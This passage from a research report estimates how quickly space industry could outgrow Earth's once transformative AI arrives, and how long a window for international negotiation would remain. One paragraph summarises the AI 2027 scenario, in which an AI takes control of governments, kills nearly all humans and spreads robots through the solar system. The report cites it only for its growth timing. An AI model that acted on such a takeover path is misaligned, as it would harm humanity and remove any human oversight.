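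Article IX requires states to pay "due regard" to one another's interests. A state that expects its activity to cause potentially harmful interference with others must consult them first, but it does not need their agreement. No state is known to have formally used this procedure. A government that considered the treaty an obstacle could withdraw under Article XVI on one year's notice.

Attempts to add detail have not produced binding rules that the main space powers accept. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for an international system to govern mining once it was about to become feasible, but the biggest space powers stayed out, as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* notes. The United States and its partners launched the non-binding Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 50 countries have signed them, though China and Russia have not. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not inherently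 national appropriation, and that operators should set up "safety zones" in which they share plans and avoid interfering with one another.

A UN working group is trying to write principles on space mining for all countries. In 2025 its members broadly agreed on non-appropriation and peaceful use, according to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). At its April 2026 session, recorded in the United Nations' *Outer Space* transcript, the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September, hold up to six extra meetings starting on 24 September, and aim for consensus by 2027. The principles would be recommendations, so nobody would have to wait for them before mining.

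### Who owns the ore

The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws. None gives a company ownership of ore still in the ground, since that would come close to claiming territory. A lunar mining company therefore could not use its deposit as collateral for a loan, as mining companies on Earth can, and a competitor could land next to its mine.

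Deep-sea mining shows how long this kind of uncertainty can last. In the 1970s, companies were testing equipment to collect metal-rich rocks from the Pacific floor. A 1982 treaty put the international seabed under an international authority, which was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining in 2025. Nobody had mined there commercially by then, though low metal prices also contributed. In April 2025 the White House ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, without waiting for the authority.

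Legal doubt could hold back private investors for years, but a government that pays for its own robots and launches would not need their money. Neither would a company as rich as SpaceX, if its government backed it.

### Planetary protection

Planetary protection means keeping Earth's microbes off worlds where scientists might look for life, and keeping any alien microbes off Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sorts missions into five categories.

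| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Some rocky asteroids | None |
| II | The Moon, Venus, carbon-rich asteroids | Plans and reports |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars, Europa and Enceladus | Clean assembly, or a low chance of crashing there |
| IV | Landers on those worlds | Strict limits on microbes |
| V | Anything that returns to Earth | None extra from the Moon and most asteroids, strict containment from Mars |

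Planetary protection rules for the Moon are light because nothing from Earth could grow there. A mission to the lunar poles has to list all the organic materials it carries, since these could contaminate the ice that scientists want to study. Missions elsewhere on the Moon only have to list their rocket exhaust. Keeping these records might take a few weeks, and engineers could do it during construction.

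Planetary protection rules limit Mars landers to 300 bacterial spores per square metre and 300,000 in total. A Starship has roughly 1,500 square metres of outer skin, so even at the permitted density it would carry 450,000 spores, excluding cargo. Permission to mine Martian ice would be even harder to get, because melting the ice creates places where microbes might grow. Cleaning thousands of tonnes of machinery to this standard could add a year or more, which is another reason for industry to start elsewhere.

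COSPAR can't punish anyone. Article IX of the treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" but doesn't define the term. In 2019 an Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades (tiny, hardy animals) that a private group had added without telling the American regulators who reviewed the payload. Nobody faced a penalty. A government in a hurry could ignore the Mars limits just as easily, though its own scientists would object.

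### Opposition, dependence and rivalry

People who live near launch sites have slowed SpaceX very little so far. Eighty residents near the Texas site sued in April 2026, saying sonic booms had damaged their homes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Mexico seeks U.S. talks over SpaceX airspace use as launch expansion looms* (2026). The FAA is studying closures of nearby public land for up to 2,000 hours a year, or almost a quarter of the time. In Louisiana, where SpaceX plans its next site, officials rushed to welcome the project despite residents' concerns, according to The Lens' *'History repeats itself'* (2026).

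A foreign government is harder to overrule. Mexico wants talks about flights through its airspace and, if necessary, moving the Texas site. Mexico has not formally asked for the move, which would take years. The new Louisiana site is not due to host its first launch until 2029.

Relying on a few companies also risks delay if a failure grounds one of their rockets. SpaceX made 85 per cent of America's 193 orbital launches in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *White House Targets Support for 1,000 Launches Per Year by 2030* (2026). After a Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, the type was back in service in about two weeks, but NASA's Space Shuttle was grounded for more than two years after each of its two fatal accidents. A programme that depended on one type of rocket could be delayed as long, though robot factories would make it cheap to build a second type.

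Political leaders' changes of mind have caused far longer delays than permits have. In 2004 President Bush set a goal of returning astronauts to the Moon by 2020. President Obama dropped it in 2010, and the first Trump administration revived it in 2017. The target is now 2028. Technical problems and tight budgets caused part of the delay. Transformative AI would ease both, but a new president could still cancel the programme.

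Rivalry between countries can speed up space projects, or delay them by breaking up partnerships. SpacePolicyOnline describes growing pressure on the United States to land astronauts on the Moon before China does, and the US transportation secretary used the race to justify the environmental waiver. Europe's Mars rover was due to launch on a Russian rocket in 2022, but the partnership ended after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the launch is now planned for 2028.

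### Whether competition would sweep restraint away

*Space governance* argues that a serious delay might require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments fear falling behind. American officials have recently cited competition as a reason to drop reviews that once seemed routine, which fits this argument. Countries can also cite each other's haste to justify their own.

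However, a company could not hide a Starship launch, and governments control launch sites. An American company needs a US licence even to launch from abroad. In 2018 the start-up Swarm put four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after American regulators had refused permission. It paid a $900,000 fine and later got approval for a larger network. That penalty would not deter a company as rich as SpaceX, but a government could also close the company's launch pads.

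An agreement to delay large-scale space industry may need few parties. SpaceX and China together launched more than nine-tenths of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, so the US and Chinese governments could stop most launches without other countries' help. That would become harder once robot factories let other countries build large rockets. Governments can delay launches because they control the launch sites, but they would do so only if they feared the consequences of rushing more than they feared each other.

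### What would survive a fast industrial explosion

Governments can approve things quickly when they think the stakes are high. In December 2020 American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after its makers applied, whereas a normal review takes most of a year. The rough guesses in the right-hand column assume similar urgency.

| Source of delay | At today's pace | In an urgent build-up |
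|---|---|---|
| Licence for a new type of flight | About 10 weeks | Days or weeks |
| Large new launch site | 2 to 4 years | 6 to 12 months |
| Approval of a reactor | Up to a few years, mostly overlapping | A few months |
| Doubt about who owns the ore | Years for private investors | None for a state |
| Planetary protection on the Moon | Weeks | None |
| Planetary protection on Mars | A year or more | Weeks, if the state ignores the limits |
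| Neighbouring countries' objections | Months to years | Months to years |
| Leaders deciding to wait | Years | Years |

Most domestic rules would cause little delay, because a government that wanted the industry could rewrite them. Foreign objections would last longer. A neighbour under a flight path can protest, refuse to close its airspace or threaten to restrict trade, and ozone loss would give every country a reason to object to very large launch programmes. A powerful state might still override all these objections, but doing so would somewhat weaken its alliances.

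Law and planetary protection would probably delay a determined state with its own launch sites by less than six months in sending its first mining equipment to the Moon. A private company without its government's support might wait several years. Only a decision by the leading powers to hold back could add a decade, and existing law would not force them to hold back.

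## Published estimates and what each one assumes

The few published estimates of how soon industry could spread through the solar system range from a year or two after AI takes over AI research to several centuries from now. They use different starting points and endpoints. In Epoch AI's opinion newsletter, JS Denain and Anson Ho quote one of the shortest, from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI could improve that fast, but they question whether a shortage of skilled workers is the only obstacle to developing such technologies.

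In an essay, Epoch AI recommends exploratory engineering, which means working out in detail what known physics would allow people to build. Epoch AI could think of only one public example that includes assumptions about AI, Binder's solar design, and that design is limited to Earth. It admits that it chose its success stories, such as Arthur C. Clarke's description of communications satellites about 19 years early, to make its point. Exploratory engineering is good for showing that a machine is possible but much worse for predicting when anyone will build it.

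### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed calculation is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation could colonise other galaxies quite easily, which would make the absence of visible aliens harder to explain. Launching probes to those galaxies would take a lot of energy, so they designed a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, to be built from material mined from Mercury.

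The plan is a feedback loop. Solar panels on Mercury power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space. Factories turn the rock into collectors, which beam power back to the planet, and the machines use it to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The loop starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector ends up as usable power at Mercury.
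- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost.
- Turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years and 85 days, moving most of the mass in the last four years.

Working through the first year shows why it goes so fast. In full sunlight at Mercury's distance, one square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts. A third of that is 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that is 0.3. Lifting a kilogram to escape speed takes about 9 megajoules, so 0.3 gigawatts can launch about a million tonnes a year. Half of it becomes collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre in this design, enough for 134 square kilometres. Each collector therefore repays the energy that went into it in under three days, and nearly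 all the delay comes from the five-year wait. Binder's formula for lags gives the growth rate:

g = 134 × e^(−g × 5), so g ≈ 0.98 a year

That is a doubling about every eight and a half months. As a rough check, the collectors grow from one square kilometre to about 42 million billion, which is 55 doublings, and the last collectors start work around year 36, so each doubling takes about eight months on average.

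The time it takes to make and place a collector matters much more than the collector's quality. If collectors delivered one-thirteenth as much power per kilogram, close to what panels made from local soil might deliver at Mercury, the doubling time would rise only to about 14 months. If making and placing a collector took one year instead of five, the doubling time would fall to ten weeks, and if it took a month, to 12 days. Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are not all that important as long as the loop works. That is true of the panels, but the estimate depends mostly on the five-year figure, which is a guess.

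The estimate's main omission is machinery. It counts the energy for digging, refining and launching, but assumes that there are always enough diggers, refineries and launchers to use it. In the final four years, those machines would have to lift an average of 2.6 trillion tonnes a second, more than a thousand times the mass of steel the world produces in a year. The estimate also assumes that nothing wears out and no parts are needed from Earth, and it counts time only from when the first panels are working on a planet where nobody has yet landed.

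Waste heat is also a problem. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the launchers released just a tenth of that amount as heat on the planet, spread evenly over four years, the surface would have to reach around 4,000 °C to radiate it away, hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the ground at about 730 °C would stretch the work to over 1,300 years. Builders might get around this by launching the rock hot and letting it cool in space, since the waste heat would warm each kilogram by only about 550 °C. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core but do not work out a solution.

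They give 31 years as the length of a project that begins with all the technology in hand, not as a forecast. They treat self-copying machines and AI as plausible for humans within the next few millennia, and say that estimating when, how and if anyone could build such machines is a far more subtle task than showing that physics allows them.

Off-world industry would overtake Earth's well before the loop used up Mercury. Supplying 20 terawatts would take about 6,600 square kilometres of these collectors, which the loop would reach about 11 years after the first panels started work. That may be a little late, because this simplified version of the loop takes about 35 years to use up the planet, slightly longer than the paper's. Heat would hardly matter at that stage, because Mercury already receives thousands of times that much power from the Sun.

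### Twenty to sixty years for a swarm

JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, estimated in 2025 that construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. Construction would take between 20 and 60 years, so the swarm would be complete between 2055 and 2120. The estimate appears in the forum post about competition for the Sun's energy on which Davidson commented.

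When a reader asked where the confidence in those limits came from, the astrobiologist conceded that the range appeared to come out of nowhere and told readers to treat it as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject. The range rests mostly on a private reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model that includes variations such as mining asteroids, building closer to the Sun, accounting for refining and speeding up construction. Nobody else can check this model because it remains unpublished, partly because it is unfinished and partly because the astrobiologist worries that showing swarms to be easier than people think could be dangerous. With the same 55 doublings, 20 to 60 years would mean one doubling every four to thirteen months.

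The post also criticises the 2013 paper for ignoring what refining requires. This is only half right, because the paper leaves out the refineries themselves but devotes nine-tenths of its energy budget to refining and losses.

JordanStone thinks builders would use asteroids instead of Mercury. That would avoid the heat of taking a planet apart, but the whole main belt has less than 1 per cent of Mercury's mass. If half of it were usable, a full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun could weigh only about 28 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would weigh 8 grams per square metre if it were iron. That would be enough material for the film, with little left for struts and generators.

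One figure in the post needs correcting. It puts the output of 0.1 per cent of a swarm at 700 million times Earth's energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 20 terawatts:

0.001 × 3.8 × 10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹³) = 1.9 × 10¹⁰

The ratio is therefore about 19 billion, or about 6 billion if the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch. The post also claims that reaching 0.1 per cent of a swarm takes at least 80 per cent of the construction time. This is correct, because growing from a thousandth of a swarm to a whole one takes only ten of the 55 doublings.

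One commenter thought 20 years was far too long. Mercury weighs roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a starting colony of 10⁹ kilograms would have to grow 10¹⁴-fold to convert all of it. That is about 47 doublings, which take about four years at one a month and 47 years at one a year. The commenter set aside heat, which is a bigger problem with monthly doublings than in the 2013 paper because half the planet would be converted in the final month.

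The starting colony would also take a lot of work to build. It weighs a million tonnes, and a 100-tonne seed on the Moon might take 13 to 40 years to grow that large. Another commenter compared today's proposals for self-copying space factories to a medieval blacksmith facing a gigafactory, and thought only a joint research effort larger than Apollo could close the gap quickly. Transformative AI might supply such an effort, but neither JordanStone nor the first commenter estimated how long it would take.

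### Claims with AI at the start

The scenario AI 2027, published in 2025, is unusual in covering the whole path from AI to space industry. In the version where companies and countries keep racing, AI becomes far better than the best human experts by mid-2028 and directs the building of robot factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of that year. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the human one. In late 2029 robots speed up manufacturing for space exploration. In 2030 the AI kills nearly all humans and its robots spread through the solar system. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material and made it into rings of satellites around the Sun.

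That last date implies much faster growth in space than the scenario describes on Earth. If the robots had a million tonnes of equipment off Earth at the start of 2030, a full year of launches at the ceiling calculated earlier, reaching two trillion tonnes in five years would take 21 doublings, or one every three months. If each tonne of equipment launched 100 tonnes of material, the equipment would need only 14 doublings, or one every four months. The writers defend fast growth by noting that plants and insects can double in weeks, but no worked-out design for an off-world factory comes close to that.

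A Dyson swarm of two trillion tonnes would be very small. It would deliver about 230,000 terawatts if it orbited at Earth's distance from the Sun and its collectors were as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's. That is more than 10,000 times what humanity uses now, but less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The scenario also assumes no political obstacles, since the AI controls governments by then, and no expensive failures on the Moon or anywhere else.

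In autumn 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere (*Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He said the figures were six to nine months old and all "pretty made up", and a few minutes later he added them up another way and got 60 per cent by 2040.

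The gap Christiano assumed between human-level AI and a Dyson sphere is more useful for timing. He thought a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably require human-level AI within three or four years, which Patel took to imply a gap of about two years. Christiano accepted this, and guessed that the gap would be only weeks or months if measured from when AI could do literally all human cognitive work.

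His milestone is unclear because he described the sphere in two different ways. He first defined it as roughly a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is nearly half the Sun's output. Later he described it as a billionfold growth from today, which is almost 9,000 times less, or 13 doublings. His two years also can't be compared with the 31 years of the Mercury plan, because the question was about being able to build a sphere, and construction time never came up.

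### Claims without AI, and a crowd of forecasters

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes building a swarm from Mars. It estimates that setting up the first equipment would take two launch windows, or about four years, and that the swarm would supply enough energy for Earth about 50 years after the first spacecraft leaves. The paper suggests starting construction in the late 2030s and powering Earth by 2090. Those dates depended on a large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

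This Mars plan and Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan could both stop at roughly today's energy use, which the Mars plan reaches in 50 years and the Mercury plan in 11. The 50 years includes the flight and setup, and Mars gets less than a tenth of Mercury's sunlight. In the Mars model, putting one more percentage point of the swarm's power back into construction reaches the target only a few months sooner.

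Metaculus forecasters are far more sceptical. By November 2025, 46 of them had answered the question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), and they put the chance at 0.3 per cent. About a year earlier, 37 forecasters had put it at 1 per cent, with a range from 0.1 to 10. This is the closest thing to a direct forecast of the delay, but the sample is small, and forecasters had little incentive to work carefully on a question that will not resolve until 2036. A low chance of a Dyson swarm is also compatible with a much higher chance of lunar mines or self-copying factories within five years.

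An older question, Metaculus' *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020), does not mention AI. In a copy from late 2024, the median of 63 forecasters was the year 2314, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 2103 to 4319. The target is about 19 million times today's energy use, or 24 doublings. Reaching it by 2314 would take one doubling every 12 years, and reaching it by 2103 would take one every three years. Even the faster rate is slower than Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy, so most of these forecasters expected either no industrial explosion or one that would stop long before this point.

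### What companies have promised

Company targets have the earliest dates, and nearly all are for satellites built on Earth. Shotwell, SpaceX's president, says the company's first data-centre satellite, with solar panels 70 metres across, will be ready to launch in 2027 (Via Satellite, *September 2026 Issue*, 2026). Google and the satellite firm Planet plan to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and Fortune reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects data centres in space to seem normal in "a decade or so".

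Musk has bigger ambitions but gives fewer dates for them. According to Fortune, he told an interviewer that SpaceX will launch more AI than everything else on Earth combined if some of his predictions come true. In a transcript published by The Singju Post, he talks about launching 100 gigawatts of computing from Earth and ultimately a terawatt, which would take millions of tonnes of launches. A terawatt is a twentieth of the power humanity uses now. Even if SpaceX reached it, the hardware would come from Earth and off-world industry would still be more than four doublings short of overtaking Earth's. The company's only target for self-built industry is the lunar city, which Musk says could take less than ten years.

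### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the milestones by how many years each would take to reach from the same starting point, the 10-megawatt plant in the earlier illustrative timeline, which builds most of its own expansion. One milestone comes from a forum post. *Which occurs first* counts 17 exawatts (17 million terawatts) as a Dyson sphere, which is about a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth but less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output.

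| Milestone | Doublings | One a month | One every 8 months | One a year | One every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking Earth (20 terawatts) | 21 | 2 | 14 | 21 | 42 |
| 17 exawatts | 41 | 3 | 27 | 41 | 82 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 45 | 4 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Half the Sun's output | 64 | 5 | 43 | 64 | 128 |

Changing the milestone can triple the wait, while shortening the doubling time from two years to one month divides it by 24. The term "Dyson sphere" can refer to amounts of power that differ by a factor of ten million, but with monthly doublings that difference changes the date by only about two years.

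The argument over Mercury shows the effect of doubling time most clearly, because the two estimates differ almost entirely in the assumed speed at which machines can make more machines. The commenter's 47 doublings take about four years at one a month. At the eight months per doubling implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, they take 31 years, the same as the paper's figure.

Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from when they start counting. Counting from the arrival of AI adds the years spent on robot factories, launches and failed first attempts. Those years matter little in a 60-year estimate but could easily exceed the growth period in one that assumes monthly doublings. The shortest estimates also leave out most of these stages. Metzger and colleagues' lunar model is the only one in the table below that follows a factory part by part.

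| Author and date | Clock starts | Milestone | Years | Doubling time | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | First square kilometre of panels works on Mercury | All of Mercury mined | 31 | About 8 months (implied) | Machinery, wear, surface heat, getting there |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2016 | First landing on the Moon | Up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment | 12 | About 1 year | Breakdowns that robots cannot repair |
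| *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, 2021 | First spacecraft leaves for Mars | Enough power for Earth | About 50 | Not compared here | Transformative AI |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel, 2023 | Human-level AI | Able to build a Dyson sphere | About 2 | None given | Building it |
| JordanStone, 2025 | Construction begins, 2035 to 2060 | Full swarm | 20 to 60 | 4 to 13 months (implied) | A published model |
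| Commenter on that post, 2025 | Million-tonne colony exists | All of Mercury mined | 4 | 1 month | Heat, growing the colony |
| AI 2027, 2025 | AI passes the best human experts, 2028 | Trillions of tonnes in solar orbit | About 7 | 3 to 4 months in space (implied) | Politics, failed first attempts |
| will_aldred's question, 2025 forecast | AGI | Swarm under construction | 0.3 per cent chance within 5 | None given | Reasons for the forecast |
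| Musk, 2026 | February 2026 | Self-growing lunar city | Under 10 | None given | Closure, a schedule for the factories |

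## How long a window for negotiation would remain

No published estimate covers every stage between transformative AI and an off-world industry larger than Earth's. The totals below are this report's own calculations from the stage lengths worked out earlier, and nobody has checked them. Year 0 is when transformative AI arrives.

| Stage, in years | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building robot factories on Earth | 2 | 5 | 10 |
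| Deciding and launching, beyond what overlaps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First landing to useful amounts of oxygen | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Useful oxygen to mostly self-built growth | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 21 doublings, from 10 megawatts to 20 terawatts | 14 | 31.5 | 63 |

The fast case assumes wartime urgency on Earth and uses the eight-month doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. The middle and slow cases use 18 months and three years, both within the earlier guess for a lunar factory. The slow case also assumes that robots' hands stay clumsy for years and that the lunar plant needs three years to reach full output, as Turyshev allows. The middle column adds up like this:

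first extraction = 5 + 1 + 2 = year 8

mostly self-built growth = 8 + 2 = year 10

overtaking Earth = 10 + (21 × 1.5) = year 41.5

| Event | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First landing of mining equipment | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 12 |
| First extraction | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 14.5 |
| Mostly self-built growth | Year 4 | Year 10 | Year 19 |
| Overtaking Earth at today's energy use | Year 18 | Year 41.5 | Year 82 |
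| Overtaking Earth if its energy use has grown a hundredfold | Year 22 | Year 51 | Year 102 |

The window could conceivably be shorter than in the fast case. If off-world industry doubled every month, its energy use would pass Earth's present use in about year 6, but no existing design could grow that fast.

### Which input moves the dates most

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time, from its fast value to its slow one.

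| Input | First extraction | Mostly self-built growth | Overtaking Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot factories: 2 to 10 years | Years 5 to 13 | Years 7 to 15 | Years 38.5 to 46.5 |
| Deciding and launching: 0 to 2 years | Years 7 to 9 | Years 9 to 11 | Years 40.5 to 42.5 |
| Landing to self-built growth: 2 to 7 years | Years 7 to 8.5 | Years 8 to 13 | Years 39.5 to 44.5 |
| Doubling time: 8 months to 3 years | No change | No change | Years 24 to 73 |

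Doubling time has by far the largest effect on when off-world industry overtakes Earth, and learning could shorten it a lot. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in size, until the industry was doubling every three months, the 21 doublings would take about 11 years instead of 31.5. Relying on imports could delay overtaking, because the launch ceiling would add about 90 years even at 99.9 per cent closure.

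The timing of the two earlier milestones depends mostly on the robot factories on Earth, and more investment can shorten that stage only to a limited extent. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with construction lags of half a year, an economy that saves 30 per cent of its output doubles its electricity supply in 5.3 years. Saving 50 per cent cuts this to 4.3 years, but saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't help further, because machinery makers can't expand any faster. Scrapping spare buildings and equipment for parts speeds this up by a few months at most.

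If a government instead landed mining machines built in ordinary factories in year 2, then in the middle case extraction would begin in year 4 and the industry would start building most of its own expansion in year 6.

### When one power can no longer be stopped

The negotiation window is the time left for several powers to agree on rules before one of them can act alone. It could close before space mining begins if one power gets so far ahead on Earth that nobody can stop it from taking what it wants in space.

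Davidson, writing for Forethought, shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming. Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating path, and one is 50 per cent larger. At today's 3 per cent growth, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times larger.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow everyone else, because smaller countries that trade with one another can grow as a single bloc. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and Davidson calculates that if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have about half.

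If everyone else stood still, the United States would have to triple its output to reach the threshold of half the world total, and China, with about a fifth, would have to quadruple its own. Binder's model gives a rough estimate of 5.6 years for tripling and 6.6 for quadrupling, if electricity stands in for the whole economy and half of output is invested. Rivals would be growing too, so economic growth alone is unlikely to close the window before about year 6 unless AI quickly invents much better factories.

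Davidson's main doubt is that rivals might copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn more by selling their services to German factories than by waiting for American ones, so much of the new robot industry would be built abroad unless the government blocked such sales. Members of a winning bloc might also fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could overcome that fear.

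He is less sure how space would change the balance. If each country took space resources in proportion to its economy, a temporary lead would become permanent but would not grow. If the first country to arrive could shut others out, a country with 60 per cent of world output might take more than 90 per cent of the Sun's energy.

#### The critics

One of the forecasters behind AI 2027, commenting on Forethought's post, thinks the window could close much sooner because spies and engineers copy technology at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, each copy would be obsolete by the time rivals finished it. The forecaster compares a six-month lead to 50 years of progress in military technology and thinks it could be enough even for China, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded the country.

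Davidson replied that other countries would have capable AI too, either bought from the leader or their own, a few months behind. Companies with rare skills could also hold out for a better deal. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest chips, could for example wait six months and work with another AI company. But he conceded that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times more researchers, each thinking four times faster.

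Davidson and the forecaster disagree mainly about how fast factories could multiply once AI software stopped improving so quickly. The forecaster thinks the leader would have more than half of the world's useful equipment before rivals caught up in AI. Davidson thinks this would require equipment to double in under three months almost from the start. He also calculated that a single company that bought $1 trillion of equipment would have to double it every month for nine months to exceed the $400 trillion in the rest of the world (2⁹ = 512). He would still bet against this. Binder's input-output data support Davidson, since they suggest that the first doubling takes years. However, they cover only existing production methods, and the forecaster expects AI to invent new ones.

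Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected instead that nuclear weapons keep the US from dominating Russia or North Korea, even though its economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's and 1,000 times larger than North Korea's. Davidson agreed that leaving this out was an oversight. Other commenters answered that a vastly richer country might learn to destroy its rivals' missiles, or might move so much industry off Earth that a nuclear attack could not cripple it.

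In the middle case, it would take decades to move that much industry off Earth, so nuclear weapons could protect rival countries for a long time. They would be less useful for protecting access to the Moon, because few governments would risk a nuclear war over a mine. A rival that could not credibly threaten nuclear war might be unable to stop the leader from occupying the best sites.

#### What a head start is worth

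Binder points out that with output doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. For two powers that start at the same size and grow at the same pace:

size of leader / size of rival = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 2.5 times | 4 times | 256 times |

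Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson, raises the possibility that a country with twice its rival's output could have a 30-year advantage in technology, enough for military dominance. If economies doubled every year, a one-year lead would be enough to produce that gap in output. But American output was roughly twice the Soviet Union's for much of the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still matched American nuclear forces. An economy that doubles by building more of the same factories may gain a smaller technological advantage than one that pulls ahead over 30 years.

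The same podcast discusses whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. In Binder's model, a country that saved half its output would double its electricity supply about a year sooner than one that saved 30 per cent. China's investment rate is about twice America's, so China might make up for being several months behind in AI. A race that close would leave more time to negotiate.

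The first mover would also gain experience off Earth. If its industry doubled every 18 months, a leader 4.5 years ahead would complete three doublings before its rival began. If three doublings of experience doubled the growth rate, the leader would then be growing twice as fast as when it started. A larger latecomer might still overtake the leader, because it could build more machines in a single doubling than the leader had ever made, and learn more from them.

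Rivals that can stop launches would keep their influence longer if a lunar factory could not make all its own parts, because it would stall without supplies from Earth. The window for negotiating rules for the whole solar system might therefore stay open for years after space industry began making most of its own equipment. The window for the Moon's few well-lit polar ridges could close at the first large landing.

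### What takeoff speed changes

A slow takeoff would add years of warning before transformative AI arrives. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two main camps among people who expect AI to keep improving. One camp, mostly from mathematics, physics, philosophy and computer science, expects AI to speed up its own research and cause an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months. The other, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. In March 2025 Davidson estimated that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and might compress as many as ten.

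Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but current systems were not close to doing all the work people do. Both camps could accept that description, so it doesn't settle which is right.

Even a very fast takeoff would leave negotiators the time it takes to build factories. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to copy themselves would be enough to raise economic growth sharply, whereas automating research might not be. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots, extra AI workers would eventually run out of useful things to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* forecasts an intelligence explosion but economic growth orders of magnitude below what explosive-growth theorists predict. If that is right, the slow case is the most realistic for space industry even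 if AI improves very quickly.

A slow takeoff would also make a lead of a few months matter less, because the leader's AI would be only slightly better than its rivals'. But it would not lengthen every stage. Davidson notes that if the takeoff comes later, robots will have had more time to improve, so factories might multiply faster once it begins.

The window is roughly the warning time plus the industrial lag (the years from transformative AI until one power can act alone). The table assumes that between rivals of similar strength, the window closes sometime between the first landing and the start of mostly self-built growth. The window lengths are again this report's own calculations.

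| Situation | Warning | Industrial lag | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, one power far ahead | Under 1 year | About 6 months | Under 2 years |
| Fast takeoff, similar rivals, fast industry | Under 1 year | 2 to 4 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Fast takeoff, similar rivals, middle industry | Under 1 year | 6 to 10 years | 6 to 11 years |
| Slow takeoff, similar rivals, middle industry | 5 to 20 years | 6 to 10 years | 11 to 30 years |

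The six-month window in the top row comes from the AI 2027 forecaster's argument and would require AI to turn a software lead into weapons or factories almost immediately. Nearly all the evidence on factories points to a lag of years, so the rows with similar rivals seem more likely, though a military breakthrough could prove that wrong.

### How long talks take

Past negotiations give a rough idea of how much of that window an agreement might take. The table measures the length of each negotiation from the first formal drafts, invitation or session.

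| Agreement | Began | Years to signature | Years until in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1958 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1969 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Moon Agreement | 1971 | 8.5 | 13 |
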